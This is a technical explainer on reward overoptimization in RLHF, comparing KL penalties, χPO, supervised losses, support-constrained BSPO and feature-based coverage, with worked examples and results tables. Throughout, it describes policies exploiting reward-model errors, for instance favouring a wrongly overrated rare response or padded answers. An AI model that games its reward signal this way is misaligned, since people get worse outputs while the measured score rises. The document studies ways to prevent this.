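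| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | KL policy | Mixed-penalty policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Rare and good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Common and bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The true average reward is 0.26 for the reference model, 0.20 for the KL policy and 0.47 for the mixed-penalty policy. KL-penalized training has made the model worse, and it has made the safe response less probable even though raters usually preferred it in the data. Several research groups have noticed that DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response in a pair, and the example shows one way this can happen.

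The comparison slightly understates how well the KL penalty can do, because β = 0.1 is a poor setting for it. At its best setting here, about 0.22, the KL policy earns a reward of 0.42, while the mixed penalty at its best setting, about 0.07, earns 0.48. To show that tuning β can't fix the problem, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the safe response is only slightly better than the rest. The KL policy needs a small β to pick out that response, but a small β causes overoptimization on the first prompt. With probability at least 6% over datasets, the KL policy therefore falls short of always giving the safe response by at least a constant divided by log n, whatever β is. Under the mixed penalty, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n but divides 1/√n by about 32.

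An ensemble could detect this error if some of its members learned one reward function and some learned the other. If they all learned the wrong one, only a penalty on distance from the reference model would help.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty has a different weakness when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a tiny KL while its true quality is no better than the reference model's.

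For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Errors above a million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that gives such responses 0.1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by at least about 1,000 points, but its KL is only about 0.03 nats. The other 99.9% of its responses are unchanged, so its true quality hardly changes. But C(π) is about 10¹², so a chi-squared penalty would be extremely large for this policy.

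If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the KL penalty improves the policy. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed errors. Their result is therefore mainly a warning about future reward sources. The four-response example is more relevant to current reward models because its rewards stay between 0 and 1.

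Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the chi-squared divergence from another direction. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ over the reference model's outputs. Shift and scale both rewards so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it and has the same mean and standard deviation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average error above √(C(π) − 1), so

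true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √(C(π) − 1)] / ρ

With ρ = 0.6 and C(π) = 5, a policy is certain to have improved if its proxy reward rose by more than 1.6 standard deviations, and the largest possible rise at that C(π) is 2 standard deviations. For policies that choose a sequence of actions, the paper measures the divergence over the situations each policy reaches and the actions it takes. Penalizing this divergence worked better than penalizing KL divergence in four test settings, including RLHF.

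This guarantee is easier to check than the one for an uncertainty penalty, because a developer can estimate ρ by having people rate a sample of the reference model's outputs.

### From DPO to χPO

A developer can apply the mixed penalty without a separate reward model by changing DPO slightly. DPO solves the KL-optimal policy for the reward, which gives β log z plus a constant for each prompt. The mixed penalty gives β(z + log z) plus a constant. The constant again cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, therefore uses the DPO loss with log z replaced by

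φ(z) = z + log z

and its loss for a pair with ratios z_w and z_l is

loss = −log σ(clip[β φ(z_w) − β φ(z_l)])

The clip restricts the difference to the interval [−2R, 2R], where R is the range of the true rewards. The clip matters because z is a product of ratios over every token in a response and can become very large.

The KL term does not help prevent overoptimization, but the derivation depends on it. With a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy gives some low-reward responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula linking ratios to rewards fails for them. Adding the KL term keeps every probability positive because log z falls without limit as z approaches zero. This holds for any positive KL weight up to the weight on the chi-squared term.

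The new term matters most for large ratios. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response should have a reward one point higher than another whose probability has not changed. To represent that difference, DPO makes the better response 22,000 times more probable than before, while χPO makes it 8.8 times more probable.

### What χPO guarantees

The reason a chi-squared penalty works is easiest to see with a separate reward model. Let ε again be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data, and let π̂ maximize the average of r̂ minus (β/2)C(π). The reward model may overrate π̂ by as much as ε√C(π̂), but the objective also subtracts (β/2)C(π̂). The difference between these two terms never exceeds ε²/(2β), however far the policy moves, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the error. Adding the error and the penalty for the comparator π\* gives

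J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C(π\*) + (β/2) C(π\*) + ε²/(2β)

The bound depends only on the comparator's coverage, so this is a single-policy guarantee. The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β to ε/√C(π\*) makes the total 2ε√C(π\*), which matches the bound for a hard limit on coverage. The proof fails for a KL penalty, because the KL divergence can stay small while ε√C(π̂) grows.

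Huang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for χPO. Up to constant factors, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ V e^(2R) √(C(π\*) L/n) + β C(π\*) + V² e^(4R) L/(β n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, L is the logarithm of the number of policies under consideration divided by δ, and V is the largest difference between two responses' implicit rewards, β φ(z), under any of those policies. The bound requires the following:

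- The reference model wrote the compared responses.
- Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R.
- The policies under consideration include the best one under the mixed penalty for the true reward.
- V is finite, which a developer can arrange by clipping.

The best β depends on C(π\*), which developers do not know. If they make β proportional to 1/√n, the loss scales with C(π\*)/√n instead of √(C(π\*)/n). For a comparator with C(π\*) = 100, this makes the loss ten times larger.

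The exponential factors are a bigger problem. To keep the bound the same, n has to grow roughly as e^(4R), so increasing the reward range from one point to two requires about 55 times as many comparisons, and increasing it from one to five requires about nine million times as many. This is because when one response is much better than another, comparisons reveal little about how much better it is. Earlier guarantees have a similar factor, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) cites a conjecture that offline methods cannot avoid it. The theorem is good evidence about which policies χPO can compete with, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how much data a developer needs.

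Wrong labels are another concern, because the logarithmic loss on a single mislabeled pair can be very large. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which never exceeds one. The method still has a single-policy guarantee, and its loss in reward still shrinks as 1/√n if labels are flipped at random. It also has a guarantee for the harder case where an unknown process picks a fraction of the labels.

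Developers who prefer a separate reward model can use the chi-squared penalty with PPO. Huang and colleagues analyze a version that replaces π/π_ref with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which cannot exceed 1/η. This change removes V from the guarantee. This version also lets developers train the policy on unlabeled prompts, which are much cheaper to collect than comparisons.

### A test on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarization task, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the final summaries against baseline summaries. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds, with standard errors:

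| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With one pass over the data and β = 0.05, a standard setup for DPO, χPO and DPO perform about equally well. χPO does better with longer training or a weaker penalty, and at β = 0.005 DPO fails completely. So χPO mainly helps developers who have chosen bad settings, which is still valuable because good settings can be hard to identify. In later experiments with DPO, Barla and colleagues found that stopping at the lowest validation loss gave a worse model than stopping at another point.

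χPO did not prevent the decline entirely. At β = 0.05 its win rate fell by about 8 points between the second and fourth pass. Over four passes it also did better with the weaker penalty than with the stronger one, which the theory does not explain.

The same β restricts the policy much more in χPO than in DPO, and χPO's policies had a much lower KL in the experiment. Part of the difference in the lower half of the table may therefore come from the penalty's greater strength rather than its shape. A comparison at equal KL would separate the two effects. The experiment also covered only one task and one 1-billion-parameter model, and it compared χPO only with DPO.

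Dai and colleagues point out that overoptimization in DPO-type methods is partly a different problem from exploiting a reward model. DPO can overfit the stored pairs, especially over repeated passes, but it never searches for high-scoring outputs during training. The results show that χPO resists this kind of failure, but they are weaker evidence of how a chi-squared penalty would perform in PPO, where the policy keeps sampling new responses.

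### Adding a supervised loss

Another modification of DPO adds an ordinary supervised loss, which rewards the policy for assigning a high probability to responses in the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from an adversary who chooses the reward function. The policy tries to maximize, and the adversary to minimize,

α · {E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)} + preference loss of r

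The adversary searches for a reward function that makes the policy look no better than the reference model, but incurs a penalty if that function fits the comparisons poorly. A larger α makes the policy more cautious. This kind of pessimism evaluates whole policies, which is usually too hard to compute for a language model.

The derivation makes it practical by reversing the order, so that the adversary chooses r first and the policy responds. The policy's best response to r is the familiar KL-optimal policy π_r, and its value, E_π[r] − β · KL, is then β log Z. The formula for π_r also gives, for any response y,

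β log Z = r(y) − β log[π_r(y) / π_ref(y)]

Averaging over the reference model's responses and subtracting E_ref[r] leaves −β E_ref[log(π_r/π_ref)]. The reference model is fixed, so the adversary's problem becomes finding the policy that minimizes

DPO loss − αβ · E_ref[log π(y)]

The second term is a supervised loss on the reference model's responses. In practice, developers often apply it to the preferred responses in the dataset.

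Reversing the order is valid if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee under this condition. But a neural network generally cannot represent exactly the average of two other networks of the same design.

The four-response example has only two reward functions, and they have the same preference loss because neither rare response appears in the data. They also have the same supervised loss, because they differ only in swapping the rewards of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model. The extra term therefore can't break the tie, and the policy may still give the bad rare response 59.6% of the time. If the adversary could also choose the average of the two functions, it would, because the average gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5 and makes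 the policy look worse. The resulting policy would give the safe response 97% of the time and the bad rare one only 1%.

Huang and colleagues prove that the added supervised loss also fails in their two-prompt example, whatever the values of α and β. A large network could probably come close to the average of two reward functions, so the harm in practice may be smaller than in this example, which allows only two. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but the supervised loss may still be useful.

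### When the data come from another model

All of these guarantees weaken if the reference model did not write the compared responses, and a stronger penalty can then make matters worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show how a KL-penalized policy inherits the reference model's preferences. Its log odds between a better response y_w and a worse one y_l are

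log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] = log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] + [r(y_w) − r(y_l)]/β

If the reference model favors the worse response strongly enough, the best policy under the penalty does too, even when the reward estimates are perfect. When the better response's reward is one point higher and β = 0.1, this happens if the reference model gives the worse response more than 22,000 times the probability of the better one. Under the mixed penalty, a factor of 8.8 is enough if the worse response keeps its original probability. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO implicitly assumes this never happens, and that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives when it does. They accept that RLHF's policy also favors the worse response in this case, but regard that as the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

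A simulation by Barla and colleagues shows the effect on χPO. Of three possible responses, the second is the best by half a point and makes up 93% of the data, but the reference model gives it only 0.025% of the time. With β = 0.001, the mixed penalty allows a ratio of at most 501, so even a policy with perfect reward estimates would give the best response no more than about 12.5% of the time. χPO failed because it treated the best-covered response as the least certain one. DPO also failed, because it overrated responses that were rare in the data. When the reference model matched the data, χPO did better than DPO.

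The mismatch can also leave χPO with too little protection. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct problems in which the best response makes up more than half the data and a poor one appears only once. By chance, a rater may prefer the poor response in its only comparison. If that response is not unusual for the reference model, a penalty on distance from the model does little to discourage it. With two or more comparisons, DPO and χPO each have at least about a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available policy on a scale from 0 to 1. The result for χPO applies when β is at most 1/3.

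In a second construction, the situation is reversed. The reference model is already the best available policy, but the data rarely include the best response. With a probability of again at least about 10%, one unlucky label then leads DPO, χPO or DPO with a supervised loss to worsen the model, with a shortfall of more than 0.1. Neither result contradicts the guarantee for χPO, which assumes that the reference model generated the data.

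The tests by Barla and colleagues on language models used a dataset that breaks this assumption, UltraFeedback, with responses from a mixture of models including GPT-4. They compared χPO and DPO with a supervised loss against their own method, PEPO, which brings ensembles into DPO. PEPO trains several policies on separate parts of the data. When generating text, it gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It is a version of the minimum rule that doesn't need a reward model. The table shows win rates against the starting model, in percent, with Llama-3-70B as the judge:

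| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

χPO clearly improved both models, even though its guarantee did not apply, and it beat the supervised loss by 10 points on Mistral. The ensemble did better still. The figures come from each method's best epoch, so they do not show how well each one would resist longer training. They also come from a single training seed, and the standard errors reflect only the variation between prompts. Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead to the mismatch between the data and the reference model, but they varied the mismatch only in the three-response simulation.

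PEPO's guarantee does not require knowing who wrote the data, but it covers only finite lists of prompts and responses. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. For a language model, that number is too large for the guarantee to be useful, so neither χPO nor PEPO has a practical guarantee on a dataset like UltraFeedback.

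## Keeping the policy to outputs the preference data support

A support constraint limits the policy to responses that the preference data support, rather than penalizing its distance from the reference model. The policy can give the same supported response every time without penalty, but an unsupported response gets no credit, however high its score.

### A boundary instead of a price

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) states the rule for control tasks, where a policy chooses actions such as a robot's movements. The policy must give zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the data distribution. For responses, this means π(y | x) = 0 whenever μ(y | x) = 0.

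Suppose a good response makes up 1% of the data. A policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the data distribution and a C(π) of 100, so a penalty on either would discourage that policy, but a support constraint would not. A support constraint also helps when the data did not come from the reference model. In the simulation by Barla and colleagues, χPO could only rarely choose the best response, which was common in the data but rare under the reference model. A support constraint would let the policy give that response every time.

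The same freedom is dangerous when a rare response has a wrong score. One support-constrained method, the in-sample softmax, sets

π(y | x) ∝ exp(r̂(x, y)/α) if μ(y | x) > 0, and π(y | x) = 0 otherwise

Here α controls how strongly the policy favors high scores. How common a response is in the data makes no difference, as long as it can occur. In the earlier example with four responses and one wrong estimate, setting α to 0.1 makes the policy give the bad rare response 99.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the KL policy and 2.9% for the mixed-penalty policy. This policy's true average reward is 0.003, compared with 0.26 for the reference model.

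That calculation counts the rare responses as supported because the reference model can produce them. But the dataset that produced the wrong estimate happened to contain neither. If "supported" means present in the dataset, the rule excludes both, and the policy always gives the safe response and earns 0.5, more than under either penalty. So the result depends on what counts as support. Requiring responses to be in the dataset is unworkable for a language model, because almost every possible response is missing from it. Developers have to estimate which responses the data could have contained, and that estimate can be wrong too.

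### Support constraints in control tasks

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning for control. A value function is trained partly on its own estimates, so overrating one action can also inflate the estimates for the actions that lead to it. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) proposed BEAR to limit this. BEAR looks for the best policy among those that share the data's support, using the lowest of several value estimates.

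Finding that policy exactly is intractable, so BEAR limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that compares two distributions using samples from each. With few samples, the MMD between the data and a policy is close to the MMD between that policy and a uniform distribution over the data's support. A limit on MMD therefore depends mostly on which actions the data cover and less on how often each occurs. This relationship is empirical, and *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes BEAR for relying on it. The same paper found BEAR numerically unstable on some narrow datasets and argued that the constraint prevents the value function from learning to generalize beyond the data.

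Supported Policy Optimization (SPOT), a 2022 method by Wu and colleagues, directly estimates the probability density of actions in the data and discourages actions whose density is too low. This approach is easier with language models, which already calculate a probability for every possible next token.

### How BSPO works

Dai and colleagues applied the idea to RLHF with behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO). BSPO treats each token as an action, and the prompt and the text generated so far as the state. A response is supported only if every token in it is supported.

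Dai and colleagues first train a reward model that also predicts text. They keep the language model's word-prediction layer, which a reward model normally lacks, and add the scoring layer next to it. The training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.01 times a next-token loss on the preference data. The combined model ranked held-out pairs about as accurately as a standard reward model. Its word-prediction layer estimates μ(a | s), the chance that token a follows text s in the data.

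The second step changes the value function, PPO's estimate of future reward. For a token a after text s, the new rule is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average Q of the policy's next token), if μ(a | s) > 0
Q(s, a) = the lowest possible value, otherwise

The factor γ discounts later rewards, and r is zero until the last token, when the reward model scores the response. PPO then trains the policy as usual, but with this value function.

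The rule can temporarily lower the value of a good supported token. Suppose such a token leads to a reward of 2 unless an unsupported token follows it, which happens 10% of the time under the current policy. If the lowest value is −15 and there is no discounting, the good token's value is 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 15, or 0.3. This is lower than the value of another supported token that reliably leads to a reward of 1. Once the policy stops giving the unsupported token, the first token's value returns to 2. Dai and colleagues prove that the rule does not change the values of supported tokens for any policy that gives only supported tokens. They also prove that exact training with the rule improves the policy at each step until it reaches the best supported policy.

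"Best" in this theorem means best according to the reward model. The theorem assumes the reward model can be trusted on supported responses, and it does not bound the loss in true quality if that assumption is wrong.

### Deciding what counts as unsupported

A language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so a test for zero would never exclude anything. BSPO therefore treats a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is below a threshold, set to 0.0001 in the main experiments. Dai and colleagues found that the method also worked well at 0.00001 and 0.000001, but that the policy improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001. They suggest that the highest threshold excluded acceptable tokens and the lowest let through some that the data did not support.

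A threshold for each token can also exclude responses that resemble the data. If the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, a 200-token response drawn from the data distribution has an 18% chance of containing at least one of them.

The main experiments used a lowest value of −15. In a test where rewards went no lower than −10, the training curves looked much the same with lowest values of −10, −15, −20 and −25.

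This insensitivity may come partly from how PPO calculates a token's advantage, which is how much better or worse the token was than expected. In the published pseudocode, the advantage is the sum of the changes in value from that token onward, with each later change multiplied by a further factor of λ. Suppose the value is 2 before an unsupported token and −15 after it, a change of −17. If the next token is supported, the value returns to about 2, a change of +17. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, the two changes add up to −17 + 0.95 · 17 = −0.85, and with λ = 1 they cancel completely. The published settings do not include λ. The penalty had some effect, since unsupported tokens stayed rare in the experiments, but its effective size may have been much smaller than 15.

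### The main experiments

Dai and colleagues trained a gold reward model based on Llama3-8B on 57,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The gold model then relabeled 30,000 pairs to train proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B. They compared BSPO with five alternatives, all of which used the same kind of reward model:

- PPO without a KL penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
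- constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward near the level at which earlier runs began to overoptimize
- an ensemble of four reward models with the variance rule
- an ensemble of four reward models with the minimum rule

With all three proxies, the gold reward under BSPO rose throughout training and ended higher than under any alternative. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, as their proxy rewards kept rising while their gold rewards fell. Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing, so the proxy reward alone was a poor sign of when to stop training. With the largest proxy, BSPO also had the highest win rate against the original Alpaca-7B.

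Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with PPO at several KL weights. The gold reward kept rising under BSPO at KL distances where it had already begun to fall for the KL-penalized policies. This supports their argument that the region where a reward model is accurate does not have the same shape as a region of small KL. A KL penalty has to be strong enough for the worst direction the policy could move in, so it also limits movement in safe directions.

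The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the runs that overoptimized and stayed low under BSPO. However, BSPO trains directly against these tokens, so its low count mainly shows that the constraint took effect. Response length may explain part of the rise, because responses from plain PPO and the variance rule grew almost to the maximum length, and longer responses have more chances to contain unsupported tokens.

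The same caution applies to the finding that the proxy is more accurate on supported responses. The figures of 75.9% and 58.1% come from the run with the largest gap. The other two runs gave 71.6% against 62.3% and 74.8% against 59.0%. The averages across all three, 74.1% and 59.8%, are still far apart, but support may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also had more time to find the proxy's errors. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of similar length from the same stage of training would show how much of the gap comes from support.

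### Were the ensembles given a fair test?

In the tests by Coste and colleagues, ensembles stopped overoptimization in PPO only when combined with a small KL penalty. Dai and colleagues don't mention a KL penalty when describing their ensembles, and their published settings give no KL weight for any method, but the pseudocode for BSPO includes a KL penalty. If the ensembles ran without one, their decline repeats Coste and colleagues' result and is weak evidence of how BSPO compares with a well-tuned ensemble.

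Dai and colleagues were also testing their own method, so they had more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the others. But BSPO also did well in their further tests. With 15% of the labels flipped, every method reached a lower gold reward, but BSPO still did best. On AlpacaFarm, a smaller dataset with 20,000 pairs for the proxy, PPO and the minimum rule overoptimized sooner, while the gold reward under BSPO kept rising. BSPO also won 74% of comparisons against DPO and 70% against DPO with a supervised loss.

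The most informative of these tests replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as the judge. The reward model had 7 billion parameters and learned from the original UltraFeedback labels, with 83% accuracy on held-out pairs. The table shows win rates against the starting model, in percent:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Minimum rule | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

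At 158 steps, BSPO won 57% of direct comparisons with the minimum rule and 63% with PPO. These leads are moderate and come from two checkpoints, and they do not show whether BSPO would eventually decline too. The test is still more realistic than the ones with a gold model, because the labels did not come from the judge.

### An outside test

Ono and colleagues included BSPO among the baselines for their own method. They found no public code, so they wrote their own version and chose the best of three thresholds for each dataset. The table gives BSPO's win rates against reference responses and its lead, in percentage points, over the starting model, plain training and the variance rule:

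| Task and policy | BSPO win rate | Lead over start | Lead over plain training | Lead over variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 40.4 | +24.7 | +19.4 | +34.3 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.3 | +51.0 | +11.4 | +18.7 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 50.0 | +24.8 | −13.6 | +11.9 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 63.1 | +27.5 | −26.8 | −18.7 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.3 | −6.5 | +4.4 | −7.0 |
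| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 43.8 | −4.1 | +1.5 | −3.1 |

For Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, BSPO did better than every other method, including the one Ono and colleagues proposed. BSPO beat the variance rule in three of the six settings. It made both policies worse on instructions, although that task used AlpacaFarm, where Dai and colleagues had seen steady improvement.

The largest loss is on summaries with Qwen2.5 3B, where plain training reached almost 90%. The reward model there evidently remained reliable even as the policy moved away from its data, and the constraint may have kept the policy from following it. Ono and colleagues may also have implemented BSPO differently from its designers, and the last four rows each come from a single run. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the uniform success in the original experiments.

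In Ono and colleagues' tests, BSPO also took 25% to 32% longer per training step than plain Dr.GRPO, which doesn't train a value function. Dai and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible, but they compare BSPO with ordinary PPO, which already trains one.

### Supported does not mean well covered

C(π) can be enormous even when a policy gives only supported responses, because BSPO applies its threshold to each token separately, while a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose ten tokens in a response each had a 1% chance in context and every other token was certain. The response passes easily, since 1% is a hundred times the threshold, but it would appear only once in 10²⁰ draws from the data distribution. A policy that always gives this response has a C(π) of 10²⁰, which makes the guarantee based on coverage useless.

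The earlier response, which had a one-in-100,000 chance and a score five points too high, could pass the same way, for example if five of its tokens each had a 10% chance. BSPO would then let the policy give it every time, whereas the mixed penalty would keep it rare.

A threshold on the probability of the whole response would limit C(π), but is impractical for long text. If tokens in ordinary writing have a typical probability of 1/e, or about 37%, a 200-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. A threshold low enough to admit that response allows C(π) to reach 10⁸⁷.

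Sampling from a model of the data gives a much tighter limit. If a developer draws N responses from the data distribution and returns the best one, no response can become more than N times as probable as it was under that distribution, so C(π) is at most N. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same idea in control tasks. They trained a policy only to imitate the data, drew several actions from it at each step and used a separate value function to choose among them. The average success rate over 30 tasks was 68%, compared with 48% when the policy was trained on the same kind of value function. As with best-of-N, a larger N makes errors in the values more likely to affect the choice.

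Keeping to supported outputs also leaves the proxy's errors on those outputs in place. The proxy misjudged about a quarter of the pairs with supported responses, so PPO can still exploit many errors without leaving the supported region. Response E in the invented example, the long-winded answer that raters liked too much, is fully supported. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model has learned people's preferences well. They note that BSPO's responses stayed moderate in length without explicit length control, which suggests that much of the lengthening under PPO took place outside the supported region. Staying inside that region would not help with a bias toward length in the labels themselves.

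Prompts unlike those in the preference data are a further problem. Dai and colleagues note that the reward model may not be able to score any response to such a prompt reliably. BSPO cannot indicate when this happens, because its word-prediction layer gives some tokens a high probability after any prompt, and the method treats those tokens as supported. For these prompts, the estimate of support is in effect an extrapolation, and it comes from the same network as the reward.

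*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes a method that trains robot policies in simulation while keeping them within the support of a policy that works in the real world. The method provably finds the best policy within that support, assuming that every behavior the support allows transfers from the simulator to reality. The equivalent assumption in RLHF would be that the reward model is accurate on every response made of supported tokens, and an accuracy of 74% falls well short of that.

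### The cost of excluding good responses

In the invented example, a support constraint rejected response D, which was new, excellent and correctly scored. How much quality the policy loses this way depends on the preference data. If the data already contain excellent responses, the policy can learn to give those more often, but if most of the responses are mediocre, the best one the constraint allows may be much worse than what the model could write.

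Lin and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning at different levels of caution on a robot task that involves moving two cubes. The method lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data, and a penalty weight sets by how much. The policy left the region of typical data least often at a weight of 2, but it succeeded most often at a weight of 10. Still larger weights reduced success without keeping the policy any closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty lowers all the values together, until good and bad actions have nearly the same value. BSPO should be less prone to this because its rule doesn't change the values of supported tokens once the policy produces only those. But the setting that best enforces the constraint need not produce the best policy, so it is risky to choose a threshold by counting unsupported tokens.

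Some recent methods allow the policy to take certain actions outside the data. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) penalize an unfamiliar action only if its likely result is bad. They train one generative model on the actions in the data and another on the situations, and treat an action or situation as unfamiliar if the model reconstructs it poorly from a noisy copy. A further model predicts the situation an unfamiliar action would lead to. If that situation is familiar and at least as valuable as the one that follows the best familiar action, the method gives the action a bonus. Otherwise it pushes the action's value toward the minimum. Wang and colleagues report the clearest gains on datasets collected by mediocre policies, where keeping strictly to the data limits the policy most.

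This test works because a robot can make an unusual movement and end up in an ordinary position. That is harder with text. An unsupported token stays in the text that follows it, so an exact test would always classify the new situation as unfamiliar too. To allow a response such as D, a developer would need a measure that detects when an unusual wording expresses something the data cover well. Token probabilities are a poor guide to this, because a correct answer in an unexpected phrasing and a nonsensical one can both contain a token below the threshold.

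## Measuring coverage in the reward model's own features

A reward model already contains a measure of similarity that depends less on exact wording than token probabilities do. The layers before the last one turn a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Two answers with the same meaning but different wording can have nearly the same features, even if one contains a token that almost never appears in the data.

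The reward model gives a response y the reward θ · φ(y), where φ(y) are the response's features and θ are the weights. If training leaves the features fixed and the true reward also has this form, only θ is unknown. The same formula then measures both how uncertain a response's reward is and how well the data cover that response.

### One formula for uncertainty and coverage

The difference in reward between two responses is θ · u, where u is the difference between their features. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the feature differences in the n training comparisons. The data's covariance matrix is

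A = (1/n) Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

and the length of a new difference u, measured by the inverse of that matrix, is

ℓ(u) = √(uᵀA⁻¹u)

This length is large if u points in a direction in which the compared responses seldom differed.

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences over the training comparisons. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error on a new difference u is at most ε · ℓ(u), so the length ℓ(u) measures how well the training data cover u. This is the earlier limit ε√C(π), with ℓ(u)² in place of the coverage coefficient. The same length also gives the uncertainty, since the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about 2ℓ(u)/√n when raters are almost evenly split. With a separate feature for each response on a finite list, the formula depends only on how often the data compare each pair.

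Long responses are much less of a problem for ℓ than for C(π). The average of ℓ² over the training comparisons always equals the number of features, k, so with 4,096 features a typical comparison has an ℓ² of about 4,096 whether the responses have 20 tokens or 2,000. By comparison, C(π) was about 10⁸⁷ for a policy that always gives one typical 200-token response.

### A two-feature example

Suppose the first feature measures how much useful information a response contains and the second measures its length. In 980 of 1,000 comparisons, one response has one more unit of both, a difference of (1, 1). In the other 20, the more informative response is shorter, a difference of (1, −1). The average squared difference is 1.96 along the (1, 1) direction and 0.04 along the (1, −1) direction.

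Compared with an ordinary response, a new thorough answer has two more units of both length and information, and a new padded answer has two more units of length but no more information. Neither combination appears in the data.

thorough: u = (2, 2), ℓ² = 8/1.96 = 4.1, ℓ = 2.0
padded: u = (0, 2) = (1, 1) − (1, −1), ℓ² = 2/1.96 + 2/0.04 = 51, ℓ = 7.1

The standard error of the reward is 0.13 for the thorough answer and 0.45 for the padded one. The padded answer is closer to the ordinary one in plain distance, but its reward is much less certain because information and length nearly always increased together in the data, so the comparisons contain little evidence about whether raters liked the information or the length. A penalty of two standard errors takes 0.26 points from the thorough answer and 0.90 from the padded one. A rule that admits only responses in the dataset would exclude both.

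An ensemble of last layers could miss this uncertainty. With fixed features, the training loss is convex, so members trained to convergence on the same comparisons reach the same weights, whatever their random seeds. They would differ by about the right amount only if each were trained on a different random resample of the data.

### A best response that nobody compared

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use this measure to show how the greedy method can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds. They first bound the error in the estimated weights θ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ,

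√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀA(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ f, where f = (c/γ) · √((k + log(1/δ))/n)

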